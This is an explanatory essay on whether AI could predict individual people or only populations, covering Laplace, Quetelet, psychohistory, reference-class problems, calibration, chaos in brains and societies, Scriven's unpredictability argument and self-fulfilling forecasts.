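# Can AI Predict What Individual People Will Do, or Only What Populations Do?

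## What it means to predict a person and not a population

Insurers, pollsters, courts and employers all try to predict what people will do. Some of their predictions are about a population, such as how many of a country's drivers will crash next year, and others are about one person, such as whether a particular driver will crash. Someone who is good at the first kind of prediction may not be good at the second. Researchers disagree about how well a very capable artificial intelligence (AI) could predict individuals, and about whether anyone will ever be able to predict more than rates and averages.

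The answer matters to anyone who plans around other people's choices. A firm that expects 240 resignations a year can recruit at that pace without knowing who will leave, but a manager about to give one engineer a two-year project needs to know whether that engineer will stay. An AI that makes plans would face the same problem. Heninger and Johnson (2023) argue in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* that intelligence becomes much less useful for planning where it cannot improve predictions, although the statistics of an unpredictable system may remain predictable. The firm Simile, quoted by Stafford in *Predicting human behaviour*, is more confident and says it is developing a model that "predicts human behavior in any situation, at any scale."

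### Laplace, Quetelet and psychohistory

The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace described the most ambitious form of individual prediction in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation 1902). He imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of every thing at one instant, and that could do the calculations. For it, "nothing would be uncertain". That included human actions, since he held that even the freest will cannot act without a motive that determines it. His example was astronomy. Edmond Halley recognised that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were one body and predicted its return for late 1758 or early 1759. Alexis Clairaut then calculated the pull of Jupiter and Saturn and predicted that it would pass closest to the sun around the beginning of April 1759. Both men used a model of this particular comet rather than a rate of return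 among similar comets. Laplace thought that the human mind would always remain infinitely far from the intelligence he imagined, and he treated probability as relative partly to our ignorance and partly to our knowledge.

Adolphe Quetelet, a Belgian statistician, gave up on predicting individuals but still looked for laws that governed populations. According to Porter (2009), in *The Mathematics of Society*, he conceived his "social physics" as the counterpart of Laplace's celestial mechanics. From French criminal court records for 1826 to 1831, he concluded that one could tell in advance how many people would become murderers, forgers or poisoners, almost as one can predict births and deaths. MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* reproduces the passage. In his Belgian figures for 1825 to 1845, the yearly number of marriages varied over a range little more than half as wide as the yearly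 number of deaths, even though marriage seems to be a free choice.

In the preface to the 1842 English edition of *A Treatise on Man and the Development of His Faculties*, Quetelet warned that nobody could apply his curves to a given individual, just as nobody could use a mortality table to predict the date of one man's death. The regularity in his numbers would also last only as long as its causes. New laws or better schooling would change the numbers, and he hoped for such changes.

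Isaac Asimov built a fictional science on the same division. In his stories of the 1940s, later collected as *Foundation*, the mathematician Hari Seldon uses "psychohistory" to forecast the fall of a galactic empire. Psychohistory deals "not with man, but man-masses", as Asimov put it in a line quoted in *A Beautiful Math* (2006). Asimov, who had trained as a chemist, took the idea from the kinetic theory of gases, according to his own account, reprinted in Looper's *What Is Psychohistory In Apple TV+'s Foundation?*. Nobody can say what one molecule will do, but the average over an enormous number of them follows exact laws. Psychohistory required huge populations, and they had to be unaware of the forecast, because people who know a prediction may act on it. Asimov later introduced the Mule, a single mutant whose mental powers wreck Seldon's plan. In *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics*, Turchin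 takes the Mule as a sign that Asimov had grown uneasy with the scheme, and adds that chaos can prevent precise long-range forecasts even of crowds.

### Four kinds of prediction

Every week, doctors and parole boards deal with probabilities about one named person, a case that Asimov's division into crowds and individuals leaves out. An example helps separate four kinds of prediction. In this invented case, Maria is an engineer at a firm of 2,000 people, and her manager wants to know whether she will resign this year.

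An *aggregate prediction* describes a group without saying which member will do what. An example is "About 12% of the staff, or 240 people, will resign." Even if this turns out to be exactly right, Maria's manager can't tell from it whether Maria will be among them. But anyone can check whether it was right. Forecasts that poverty will end or a revolution will break out are harder to score, as Daily Philosophy's *Asimov's Psychohistory* points out, because people disagree about what would count.

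A *reference-class prediction* for Maria uses the rate found among people who share a few recorded features with her. If 20% of engineers with under two years' service left last year, her predicted chance of leaving is 20%, the same as for every other engineer who joined when she did. The prediction is about Maria, but all the evidence for it comes from other people.

A *person-specific prediction* uses information about Maria beyond her membership of a broad group. A forecaster who knows that she has asked about her notice period, and that her partner has accepted a job in another city, might say 70%. That is still a probability, and it still relies on experience of what such signs have meant for other people.

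A *non-statistical prediction* is a definite claim derived from a model of the person, not from rates among similar people. For example, one might predict that Maria will give notice in the last week of March, because her bonus arrives then, she has promised her partner to move by summer, and she keeps promises. This is the human equivalent of Clairaut's prediction of the comet's return. If Maria stays, the prediction was wrong, whereas her staying would not refute a forecast that she had a 20% or 70% chance of leaving.

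People make claims of this sort about one another constantly. Quetelet pointed out that his own critics did, defending free will against his statistical tables and then predicting the decisions of people they barely knew. Whether a language model can do it is disputed. Stafford reports a talk in which the researcher Dokyun Lee contrasted language models with Newtonian mechanics, which applies to both a ball kicked in New York and a rocket fired from Kenya because it describes what generates the motion. Lee argued that language models fit patterns in observed data and have no such foundation to apply in a new situation. If he is right, a model's flat statement that Maria will resign is really a person-specific prediction that omits the probability.

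A person belongs to many groups, and each group can give a different probability for what that person will do. Engineers at the firm may leave at a rate of 20%, people who joined from a competitor at 31% and people with young children at 9%, and Maria may belong to all three groups. Philosophers call this the reference-class problem, which *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) traces to John Venn and Hans Reichenbach. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid considers Karl, a student about to sit a statistics exam. One could estimate Karl's chance of failing from the rate at which he fails his other exams, or from the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are defensible, but they will usually differ, and neither uses all the available information. In medicine, *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem* (Stern,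 2010) notes that valid methods can give one patient very different risks. The outcome doesn't show which estimate was correct. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who either dies within the year or does not, and nobody sees that year more than once.

Adding more features gradually turns a reference-class prediction into a person-specific one. But in Dawid's example, as the description of a man called Sam grows more detailed, fewer people match it, until only Sam is left and there is no rate to calculate. Dawid finds little evidence that the rate would stabilize before that point.

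### Ten thousand voters

Psychohistory assumes that individual unpredictability cancels out in a crowd. A small election shows when it does.

If 10,000 voters decide independently, each with a 60% chance of choosing candidate A over candidate B, a forecaster who must predict every voter's choice does best to guess A each time and will be right about 60% of the time. If nothing more can be known about how each voter will choose, even a more intelligent forecaster can't expect to do better.

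A's share of the vote is far easier to predict, even though the forecaster still gets about 4,000 individual voters wrong. The expected count is 6,000. The standard deviation, which measures the typical distance from the expected value, is √(10,000 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 49 votes, which is half a percentage point. Results fall within two standard deviations of the expected count about 95% of the time, which puts A's share between 59% and 61%.

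Dawid discusses a card game with the same structure, which other researchers devised for an argument about scores that rate offenders' risk of violence. The player wins on three of the four suits. The player should win between 74% and 76% of 10,000 deals, and between 66% and 82% of 100 deals. For a single deal, the researchers gave a range of 12% to 99%. Dawid rejects this last range as a misuse of the method, because one deal ends in either a win or a loss, and no interval usefully describes that.

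Now suppose a news story breaks on the eve of the poll and, with equal chance, raises every voter's probability of choosing A to 65% or lowers it to 55%. A week before the story, each voter's probability is still 60%, and guessing A for everyone is still right 60% of the time on average. But A's share will now be near 65% or near 55%, so its standard deviation rises from half a point to about five points. A bigger electorate does not help, since even ten million voters would all have read the same story. This larger spread comes from a correlation of only about 0.01 between any two voters' choices, which nobody would notice by watching a pair of neighbours.

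A bigger shock can even reverse Asimov's assumption, making individuals easier to predict than the population. If the story moves everyone to either 75% or 45%, the forecaster still predicts 60% of individual votes correctly on average, but has only a 50% chance of predicting the winner.

Shared causes show up in the historical figures too. Quetelet reported that French courts of assize received about 7,000 to 8,000 accused people each year, and marvelled at how constant the number was. If the accusations had been independent events, yearly totals averaging 7,500 would mostly have stayed within about 170 of that number. His range, though rough, looks several times wider than that. Laplace found a similar discrepancy in birth registers. A sample from 1800 to 1802 had 22 boys for every 21 girls, but national tables for 1817 to 1822, covering more than five million births, showed about 16 to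 15. He calculated that independent draws from one urn would be very unlikely to produce such a gap, and concluded that the urn was only a close approximation.

### Scores and benchmarks

Studies of prediction use several measures, and a good result on one can sit beside a poor result on another.

*R²* is the share of variation in an outcome that predictions account for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the predictions' squared error to the squared error of guessing the average for everyone. A score of 0 means the predictions are no better than guessing the average, and 1 means they are perfect. *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues, 2023) uses a version that scores predictions only on people the model did not see in training. In the first election, a forecaster who gives every voter a 60% chance of choosing A has an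 R² of 0 for individuals and a nearly exact forecast of the total. If better data then show that half the voters have an 80% chance of choosing A and the other half a 40% chance, the forecaster can guess A for the first half and B for the second and be right 70% of the time, but R² rises only to 0.17.

*Calibration* is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A forecaster is calibrated at 30% if it rains on 30% of the days for which they announced a 30% chance. This is easier to achieve than it sounds. Dawid imagines a place where it rains every other day. Calibration alone cannot distinguish a forecaster there who always says 50% from one who always says 0% or 100% and is always right, because both are calibrated.

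Dawid proposes a stricter test, in which critics can check the forecaster on any set of days they can pick out with the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters work from the same information and both pass every such check, their forecasts must converge in the long run. This result is strong because it ties individual probabilities to observable frequencies, but it holds only in the limit. Someone could change the forecasts for any finite number of people and still pass, so the test doesn't give any single person a definitive probability. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* makes the related objection that people who read risk scores as individual probabilities move from a group frequency to a belief about one member without an argument for that step.

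*Test-retest consistency* is a benchmark for predicting people's answers. Researchers ask the same people the same questions twice and count how often their answers match. If people repeat 80% of their answers and a model correctly predicts 64%, the model has reached four-fifths of their consistency. A model can also exceed this benchmark. If a woman answers yes to a question 90% of the time, at random, two of her answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), but a model that always predicts yes will be right 90% of the time. The benchmark also measures what people say rather than what they do, and an employee can say in every annual survey that she intends to resign but stay in her job for decades.

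### Uncertainty that more data would remove

The *predictive ceiling* is the best accuracy any method could reach with given information, allowing for chance in the outcome. It depends on what kind of uncertainty remains. Laplace describes three urns, one full of black balls and two full of white, and asks for the probability of drawing black from urn C. With no further information, it is one third. If the player learns that urn A holds white balls, it rises to one half, and if the player also learns that B holds white balls, black is certain. The probability changes only because the player learns more. Statisticians call uncertainty that knowledge would remove *epistemic*, and chance that would survive complete knowledge *aleatoric*.

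The 60% in the election could be either kind. Every voter may be undecided until the last moment, or 6,000 may be committed to A and 4,000 to B without the forecaster knowing who supports whom. A result near 60% fits both cases, so a stable aggregate is not evidence that individuals are unpredictable. Determinism doesn't make probabilities pointless either, because, as Dawid notes, someone who believes that every outcome could be predicted with full information can still properly say 40% when they have less.

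Lundberg and colleagues split prediction error into two parts, one of which limits how accurate any algorithm can be. An algorithm must give the same prediction to everyone whose records are identical, and the prediction that minimizes expected squared error is that group's average outcome. People in the group can still have different outcomes, and the paper calls this spread irreducible error. The other part, learning error, is the squared gap between the algorithm's estimate and the true group average. The expected squared error is the sum of the two. Better algorithms and more training cases can reduce learning error, but only a change in the task, such as recording new features, can reduce the spread within groups.

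Charles, one of the children in their study, shows where the spread comes from. A model that used survey data up to age 9 predicted that his grade average at age 15 would be 3.15, but he reported 1.75. He had been taking his online classes that term in the basement, where he often played video games, and his grades recovered after his mother moved him back upstairs. This happened years after the surveys the model used, so their data could not have included it.

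Yan and Rahal (2024), in *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction*, object to calling such error irreducible. They argue that it is irreducible only given the information researchers happened to have, and they reserve the word for randomness that would remain even with perfect measurement and a perfect model. The disagreement is partly about wording, since Lundberg and colleagues also say that changing the task changes the error. But Yan and Rahal also conclude that nobody can know how close current methods are to the final limit, because nobody can observe this randomness directly. That seems right, and it means that neither a poor score nor the prospect of richer data proves whether people are predictable.

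How accurate a prediction can be also depends on the question. Yan and Rahal suggest that chance plays a different-sized role in whether someone will have a child than in when they will have one. The horizon, the time between a prediction and the event, matters too. It is easier to predict how a person will vote at the next election than three elections from now.

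## How small uncertainties grow in brains and societies

Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew the present exactly, but real forecasters have only approximate knowledge, which is often enough. Clairaut had imperfect figures for the planets and still predicted the comet's return to within about a month. In a chaotic system, however, small errors grow, and Heninger and Johnson base their reply to Laplace on this fact. Approximate knowledge of the present gives an approximate forecast only for a short time, even if exact knowledge would give an exact one.

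### Twelve bounces

Suppose a forecaster's initial error about the state of a system is δ₀, and the error grows by the same factor in every unit of time. After a time t it has grown to δ₀e^(λt), where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, measures how fast it grows. The forecast is useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for t gives the horizon:

t ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ₀)

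The quantity 1/λ is the *Lyapunov time*, in which an error grows about 2.7-fold. Some researchers instead give the error's doubling time, which is about 0.7 times as long. doc.surf's *Chaos theory* gives Lyapunov times of about a millisecond for chaotic electrical circuits, a few days for weather and 4 to 5 million years for the inner solar system. A chaotic system can therefore be predictable for as long as people need to predict it.

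Heninger (2023), in *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, uses the example of a ball bouncing between three round discs that stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless table. Physicists use this arrangement as a standard model of chaos. Pierre Gaspard and Stuart Rice were the first to analyse it in detail, according to Chalkdust's *Chaotic scattering*. Heninger's discs each have a radius R of 2 cm, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 cm.

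Suppose two balls travel on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disc is curved, they hit it at points where its surface faces in directions that differ by an angle of at least d/R. Reflection doubles this difference, so the balls leave at an angle of at least 2d/R to each other. By the time they have crossed the gap to the next disc, they are at least (2L/R) × d apart, which is five times the original distance. Each further bounce multiplies the distance by at least five.

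If the initial uncertainty is 10⁻¹⁰ m, about the width of an atom, then after 12 bounces it grows by a factor of 5¹², or 244 million, to 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disc, so one ball could hit a disc dead centre while the other missed it. Measuring the start a million times more precisely would add fewer than nine bounces (ln(10⁶)/ln 5). The width of an atom, which Heninger treats as a limit set by quantum mechanics, is too strict a limit for an object as heavy as a pinball. An 80-gram ball at walking pace could in principle start with an uncertainty nearer 10⁻¹⁷ m, but this would still give only about 22 bounces.

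Guinn (2020), in *Limits of the Technological Singularity*, uses the same logarithm to argue that exponential gains in knowledge bring only linear gains in foresight. In one example, a number is replaced every second by its square minus 1.9. If the starting value is wrong by one part in ten billion, the prediction is off by more than half after 49 seconds. Measuring the starting value a million times more precisely extends this to 74 seconds. Even an error of 10⁻³⁵, near the smallest length Guinn thinks anyone could measure, makes the prediction horizon only 3.14 times as long. Guinn concludes that machines with vastly more computing power than people may be only marginally better at predicting and planning.

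This conclusion applies to forecasters who already measure the present very precisely, but forecasters of human behaviour do not come close to that precision. In the formula, cutting the initial error a thousandfold, from half the tolerated error to a two-thousandth of it, makes the horizon eleven times as long. The same improvement to an atom-sized error in pinball extends the horizon only from twelve bounces to about sixteen. Also, the formula describes making an existing measurement more precise. The model that Lundberg and colleagues used failed to predict Charles's bad term because its data contained nothing about the basement, and more precise records of his earlier grades would not have supplied that information.

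For some systems the limit is stricter than the formula implies. *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples* (Palmer, 2024) explains an argument that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1969. Errors in the position of a large storm double about every three days, errors in individual clouds double faster, and errors in the small eddies inside clouds double faster still. Suppose a weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes and forecasts well for 7 days. Halving the size of the boxes captures finer detail, but errors in that detail grow twice as fast, so the gain is only 3.5 days. The next halving gains 1.75 days, and the total never exceeds 14 days however small the boxes become. When Palmer wrote, mathematicians had not proved that the equations of fluid motion behave this way.

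### Chaos in the brain

Heninger and Johnson wrote their essay to introduce an investigation of whether human brains are chaotic. The investigation was for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) follows a 2003 review by Korn and Faure and collects evidence from single cells up to whole brains.

Single neurons can be chaotic. The standard equations for the squid's giant nerve fibre produce steady, periodic or chaotic activity depending on the conditions, and experiments on the fibre show similar behaviour. Small networks can be chaotic too. In one group of connected neurons from guinea pigs, uncertainty about the network's state doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

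The same tissue can also switch between regular and chaotic activity. When researchers flashed a light at the retinas of salamanders and humans fewer than 9 times a second, every flash produced the same response. Above 9 flashes a second the response repeated only every second flash, above 12 only every fourth, and above 15 it became chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that processes smell is normally chaotic but becomes periodic when the rabbit detects a smell it has learned.

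The evidence is weaker for whole human brains. Electroencephalography (EEG) records electrical activity through electrodes on the head, each picking up signals from millions of neurons at once. AI Impacts reports that researchers disagree about whether ordinary EEG recordings show chaos or noise. The best figure for a whole brain comes from recordings of epileptic seizures, which are clearly chaotic, with uncertainty doubling every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds.

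More direct experiments show how far a tiny disturbance spreads. London, Roth and colleagues (2010), in *Sensitivity to perturbations in vivo implies high noise and suggests rate coding*, found that one extra spike, or electrical pulse, in a neuron of a rat's cortex produced about 28 additional spikes in the neurons it connects to. Ribeiro, Vakili and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Scaling of Novelty in the Cortex*, used light to trigger a few spikes in single neurons of awake mice. Within 132 milliseconds, about 15% of the other imaged neurons fired more. The effect soon faded from the recordings, but the network may not have returned to what it would otherwise have done, because in a chaotic network the average response to a disturbance can disappear while the activity remains permanently changed.

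How chaotic a person's brain activity is may depend on what the person is doing. *Meditative absorption shifts brain dynamics toward criticality* (2025) compared mindfulness with jhāna, a state of deep absorption, and found a significantly lower Lyapunov exponent during jhāna.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concludes that chaos in neurons typically has a Lyapunov time of less than a second. It adds that where a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would not match the original for more than a second. This second claim assumes that the prediction horizon equals the Lyapunov time. If a copy started with errors a million times smaller than the tolerated error, they would have to double about 20 times to become too large, which would take 0.1 to 0.2 seconds at the guinea pig rate and 6 to 10 seconds at the seizure rate. Still, a ten-second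 horizon would be no more useful than a one-second horizon for predicting what a person will do next month.

AI Impacts calls the claim that everything people do is unpredictable "clearly false". It acknowledges that the parts of the brain behind a given behaviour may not be chaotic at the time. Some chaos also has stable statistics, so behaviour that depends on averages remains predictable. People can also predict one another by using their own, similar brains as models.

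### From neurons to decisions

An unpredictable spike makes a decision unpredictable only if its effects persist at the level where the brain makes the decision. London and colleagues took their result as evidence that most spikes don't matter individually. If one stray spike sets off 28 more, noise would overwhelm a brain that relied on exact spike timing, unless that brain produced large, fast signals, which the team very rarely saw. They concluded that the cortex probably carries information mainly in firing rates, which average over many spikes, much as an election result combines many votes.

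Simulations support the idea that chaos in spikes can leave firing rates almost unchanged. Engelken, Monteforte and Wolf (2024), in *Sparse chaos in cortical circuits*, built model networks in which they could adjust how abruptly each neuron starts a spike. Making spikes start more abruptly eventually eliminated the chaos in many of the networks, but the distribution of firing rates hardly changed. They argue that real cortical neurons seem tuned to an intermediate condition, in which long, nearly stable periods alternate with short bursts of intense chaos.

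Some real neurons are also very consistent. In *Low-noise encoding of active touch by layer 4 in the somatosensory cortex*, Hires, Gutnisky and colleagues (2015) recorded from neurons in mice as the mice touched objects with their whiskers. The neurons' responses varied less from touch to touch than random firing would, and often as little as is theoretically possible. But these neurons handle incoming sensation, where one would expect reliability, so the result may not apply to neurons involved in choosing.

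The most relevant human evidence comes from Wang's *A week in the life of the human brain*, which describes recordings from electrodes inside the heads of twenty people over 3 to 12 days, as they talked, slept and used their devices. Their brain networks settled into stable states that predicted behaviour, and bursts of rapid, chaotic fluctuation accompanied changes in behaviour. This suggests that it is easier to predict what people will do while they continue an activity than to predict when they will switch and to what.

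If Maria, the engineer who may resign, has firmly decided to leave, neural noise might change exactly when she tells her manager, or the words she uses, but not whether she goes. If she is evenly torn, a small difference in her brain could decide whether she resigns. Everyday life also corrects many small disruptions. If Maria misses her bus, she takes the next one, so a delay at breakfast has usually disappeared by mid-morning. Other small differences grow through her interactions with other people. An irritable reply to a colleague could start a quarrel that ends in a resignation letter she can't easily take back.

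Even when a decision is this finely balanced, chaos rules out only a definite prediction, not a probabilistic one. Palmer describes how weather forecasters typically run about 50 simulations from almost identical starting conditions. The weather is in a predictable state if the simulations stay close together, but not if they spread out. Suppose someone could simulate Maria in the same way, a thousand times with tiny differences, and she resigned in 900 of the runs. The forecaster could not say for certain that she will resign, but could give her a 90% chance, which would still be a very detailed prediction about her as an individual.

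Heninger and Johnson point out that this method can also fail. In some chaotic systems the statistics themselves change unpredictably, and in others they depend on exactly how the system starts. The simulated 90% might then be badly wrong. AI Impacts makes no strong claim about whether human brains behave in either of these ways. One commenter on Heninger and Johnson's essay accepts that chaos matters for forecasting a person's exact thoughts and behaviour hours or days ahead, but says such a forecast "would be a crazy thing to expect anyway".

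### A crowded beach

Averaging removes independent errors, but members of a population respond to one another, and their responses can make the total chaotic. Suppose a town has 10,000 residents and one beach. Few people go this Sunday if few went last Sunday, because few hear about it, or if nearly everyone went, because the crowd puts people off. Let x be the share of residents who went last Sunday, and let 4x(1 − x) be the share who go this Sunday. Attendance then peaks after a Sunday when half the town went.

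If 30% of the town goes on the first Sunday, 84% go on the second and 54% on the third. Ten weeks after the first Sunday, about 4% go. Now suppose ten more people went on the first Sunday, raising the share to 30.1%. The two sequences look alike for about a month, but after ten weeks 62% of the town is on the beach rather than 4%. Errors under this rule double each week on average, so the formula gives a horizon of about ten weeks for an initial error of a tenth of a percentage point.

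The town's total attendance on any one Sunday is unpredictable, even though the rule is simple and has no randomness in it. Average attendance over many Sundays is predictable, at about half the town. A forecaster who knows this average can plan the number of parking spaces, but not the number of lifeguards needed on a particular Sunday in August.

Real examples of chaos are harder to establish. AI Impacts considers traffic, which can flow chaotically, some of the clearest evidence of chaos arising between people. It is more cautious about financial markets, where so many things vary at once that chaos is hard to distinguish from noise. Chaos is similarly hard to identify in food webs, where a population's fluctuations may come from its own chaotic dynamics or from changes in the weather.

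Peter Turchin, who looks for mathematical regularities in history, thinks chaos in societies is a greater obstacle to prediction than the behaviour of individuals, whom he calls "surprisingly predictable". The evolutionary biologist Michael Rose had argued that human creativity rules out any detailed theory of history. Turchin agreed that nobody can forecast societies very accurately far ahead, but he attributed this to sensitivity to initial conditions.

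Turchin argues that people have reason to be predictable in most daily dealings, because others need them to turn up on time and do what they said they would do. As an employer, he has dismissed people who did not. Unpredictability helps in a contest, and Turchin, who practised judo for more than ten years, recalls that anyone who falls into a pattern gets thrown. But he estimates that at least 90% of daily dealings are more like dancing, where people need to be predictable to their partners.

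Turchin limits the claim in two ways. He says routine behavior is much easier to predict than major decisions such as suicide, which is very hard to foresee in one person. He also thinks the number of suicides in the United States in 2026 is predictable within a small margin. This is consistent with his view of societies because most suicides are separate acts whose causes change slowly, so the yearly total resembles the election with independent voters. Wars and financial crashes arise from people reacting to each other, as on the beach.

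His case for predictable individuals is therefore strongest for the behaviour that forecasters least need help predicting. Maria's manager already knows that she will probably be at her desk on Monday, and wants to know when she will hand in her notice. He also makes a plausible case for chaos in societies, but he gives no Lyapunov time for a state or an economy, and without one nobody can tell whether the limit on forecasting is two years or two centuries.

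The two kinds of unpredictability can also combine. If a society magnifies small differences, a decision that could have gone either way for one person can change what happens to everyone else. AI Impacts frames this as the question of whether a single person can have a lasting impact on history, which historians still debate. In a chaotic galactic empire, Seldon's plan could fail even without a mutant like the Mule, because an ordinary official's choice might be enough to derail it.

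### How much regularity is left

Guinn, and more cautiously AI Impacts, use chaos to argue for limits on superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, disputes such arguments. Put simply, they hold that planning requires prediction, that chaotic systems are common and unpredictable, and that a superintelligence therefore could not plan well enough to exist. The essay replies that the same reasoning would rule out humans, who do exist and plan successfully in the same chaotic world.

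The argument can limit machines without also ruling out people only if humans have already found nearly all the regularities that exist. The essay argues that nobody has shown this and that it would be hard to show. A proof would have to leave room for the progress that humans still expect to make and exclude every way around a chaotic system, including controlling it. Heninger himself says that skilled pinball players avoid the parts of the table where the ball's motion is chaotic. Commenters on *You can't predict a game of pinball* object that his calculation therefore does not limit how well anyone can play.

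This reply works against Guinn's broad conclusion, but it does much less against the narrower claim that some particular predictions are impossible, which is most of what Heninger and Johnson defend. They accept that a superintelligence could far outperform people at many tasks. AI Impacts also thinks humans with the help of narrower AI probably couldn't compete with one. The remaining dispute is over how many useful regularities people have missed. The LessWrong essay offers no estimate either, and says only that there is no good reason to assume the number is small.

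In a chess experiment by Guinn, the program Stockfish searched for the best move in 100 mid-game positions, using larger and larger amounts of computation. Beyond about half a million positions searched, each doubling changed its choice only about 5% of the time. Yet, as Guinn notes, the neural network program AlphaZero, which evaluates positions differently, had already beaten Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match. Diminishing returns from extra searching could therefore easily lead someone to underestimate how much room for improvement remains.

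If better measurements of the same variables stop improving forecasts of human behaviour, chaos could be the reason, but the forecasters could also be measuring the wrong things. If a new kind of data then makes forecasts equally far ahead much more accurate, at least part of the earlier limit was due to missing information.

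## Predictions that change what people do

People can hear a forecast about themselves and act on it, whereas Halley's forecast had no effect on the comet's orbit. A *reflexive prediction* is one that changes the outcome it describes, because people learn of it or someone acts on it. Several philosophers and economists have argued that such reactions limit social forecasting even where chaos and missing data do not.

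A prediction can change behavior even if the forecaster never announces it. In an example from the philosopher Michael Scriven, an insurer turns down a driver with a terrible record. The driver infers that the insurer expects another serious accident, takes more care and never has one. Scriven (1965) admits in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* that even a comet forecast could defeat itself if it led people to intercept and destroy the comet. But in social life, the people a forecast describes are often the ones who make it false.

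### Doing the opposite

Scriven's main argument concerns a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he ends up with. This person knows everything the predictor knows about him and has time to work out what follows from it. If the information implied that he would turn left, he would work that out and turn right, and vice versa. So the information cannot imply a true prediction, and a predictor who reasons correctly from it will reach no prediction. Scriven considered this a stronger result than the familiar fact that people can defy an announced prediction. A forecaster can prevent that defiance by keeping the prediction secret, but secrecy doesn't help a predictor who cannot reach a prediction.

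An onlooker who knows that the man always does the opposite of the prediction could predict his choice if there were only two options and he was not also trying to escape the onlooker. With a hundred options, this rule excludes only one, so it does not make him perfectly predictable. Scriven thought that someone could explain the choice exactly afterwards, and that a programmer could easily make a computer behave the same way, so he was not claiming that the choice has no cause.

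David Lewis and Jane Richardson, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, point out that the argument assumes without saying so that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. They call this the Compatibility Premise and see no reason to accept it. The predictor has to calculate what the avoider will do, including the avoider's attempt to reproduce the prediction. The avoider has to reproduce the predictor's whole calculation and still have time to act. The more calculation either of them does, the more the other needs to do. For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough. It doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

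Giving the avoider unlimited time does not fix the argument. If the predictor has unlimited time too, then either both finish, which assumes the disputed premise, or neither ever stops, which Lewis and Richardson say is impossible even in principle. They grant that every predictor would fail against some possible avoider, but Scriven wanted an avoider who could escape every possible predictor.

The reply seems right, and in practice the advantage goes to whichever side can calculate more. A person with an afternoon to decide could not reproduce the calculations of a much more powerful AI. But this advantage lasts only while the AI keeps its prediction to itself, because a person who hears the prediction can defy it without calculating anything. Scriven described a test of this. Someone guesses aloud whether a person will turn his head left or right, and the person turns it the other way.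 Each guess has one chance in two of matching what an all-knowing predictor would have said. After ten rounds, the chance that none of the guesses matched is 1 in 1,024, so the person has almost certainly defied at least one guess that did.

A predictor who acts on secret knowledge may reveal it. Scriven suggested that a general with a hidden source of information about the enemy should save it for an occasion when the gain is very large, because once he uses it, the enemy will notice and adapt.

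The argument applies only to people who want to be unpredictable, as poker players and generals often do. Maria may keep her plans from her manager, but she is unlikely to decide whether to stay or leave based on what would surprise him.

### Matching pennies

Someone who can't out-calculate a predictor can still act at random. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails, then reveal them together. The matcher wins if the coins match; otherwise the evader wins. If the evader shows heads 70% of the time and the matcher finds out, the matcher can win 70% of rounds by always showing heads. But if the evader shows heads half the time, with no pattern, the matcher will win half the rounds on average, however much the matcher knows about the evader. Game theorists call this deliberate use of chance a *mixed strategy*.

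Randomising protects the evader better when there are more options. In Scriven's example, a defender can stop a nuclear attack 75% of the time by concentrating its missiles around the right city. The defence works 37.5% of the time if the attacker chooses at random between two cities, and 15% of the time if the attacker chooses among five.

Lewis and Richardson point out that a mixed strategy makes a person only as unpredictable as whatever supplies the randomness. Scriven thought that people without a coin or a quantum device could easily invent a mental procedure as unpredictable as a roulette wheel. Most people do worse when they simply try to be random. They tend to switch between heads and tails too often and avoid long runs, although 20 tosses of a fair coin have a 77% chance of including a run of at least four heads or four tails. An opponent can use this habit to predict a specific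 person, even one who is trying hard to be unpredictable. If that person switches in 60% of rounds, an opponent who always bets on a switch wins 60% of the time.

The total is also predictable when individual choices are truly random, as with the 10,000 independent voters. Scriven replies that a person can defy a statistical forecast of his own behaviour too. A man told he will show heads half the time could show heads 70% of the time instead. But in matching pennies, an opponent who noticed could then win 70% of the rounds.

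### A forecast that allows for its own effect

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting was impossible with economic theory and statistics alone. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority would change the activity it described and so become wrong. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) recounts how three economists answered him in 1954. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, writing about prices, and Herbert Simon, writing about elections, argued that a forecaster can, in principle, publish a number that accounts for the effect of publishing it.

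Suppose that candidate A would win 60% of 10,000 votes if nobody published a forecast. A polling firm then publishes one, and some voters react by helping the underdog. For every percentage point by which the forecast puts A above 50%, A loses a quarter of a point. If the firm publishes a forecast of p per cent, A's actual share is

R(p) = 60 − 0.25(p − 50)

If the firm publishes its private forecast of 60%, A gets 57.5%. If it publishes 57.5%, A gets about 58.1%. But if it publishes 58%, A gets exactly 58%, because 60 − 0.25 × 8 = 58. A number that comes true after it is published is a *fixed point* of the reaction function R.

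Simon's proof shows that such a number exists for any reaction without sudden jumps. The proof can be pictured as a square with the published share along the bottom and the actual share up the side. The diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right contains every case in which the forecast is correct. The reaction function is an unbroken line from the left edge of the square to the right edge, so it must touch the diagonal somewhere. Grunberg and Modigliani used a more general version of the same theorem, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which covers several variables at once.

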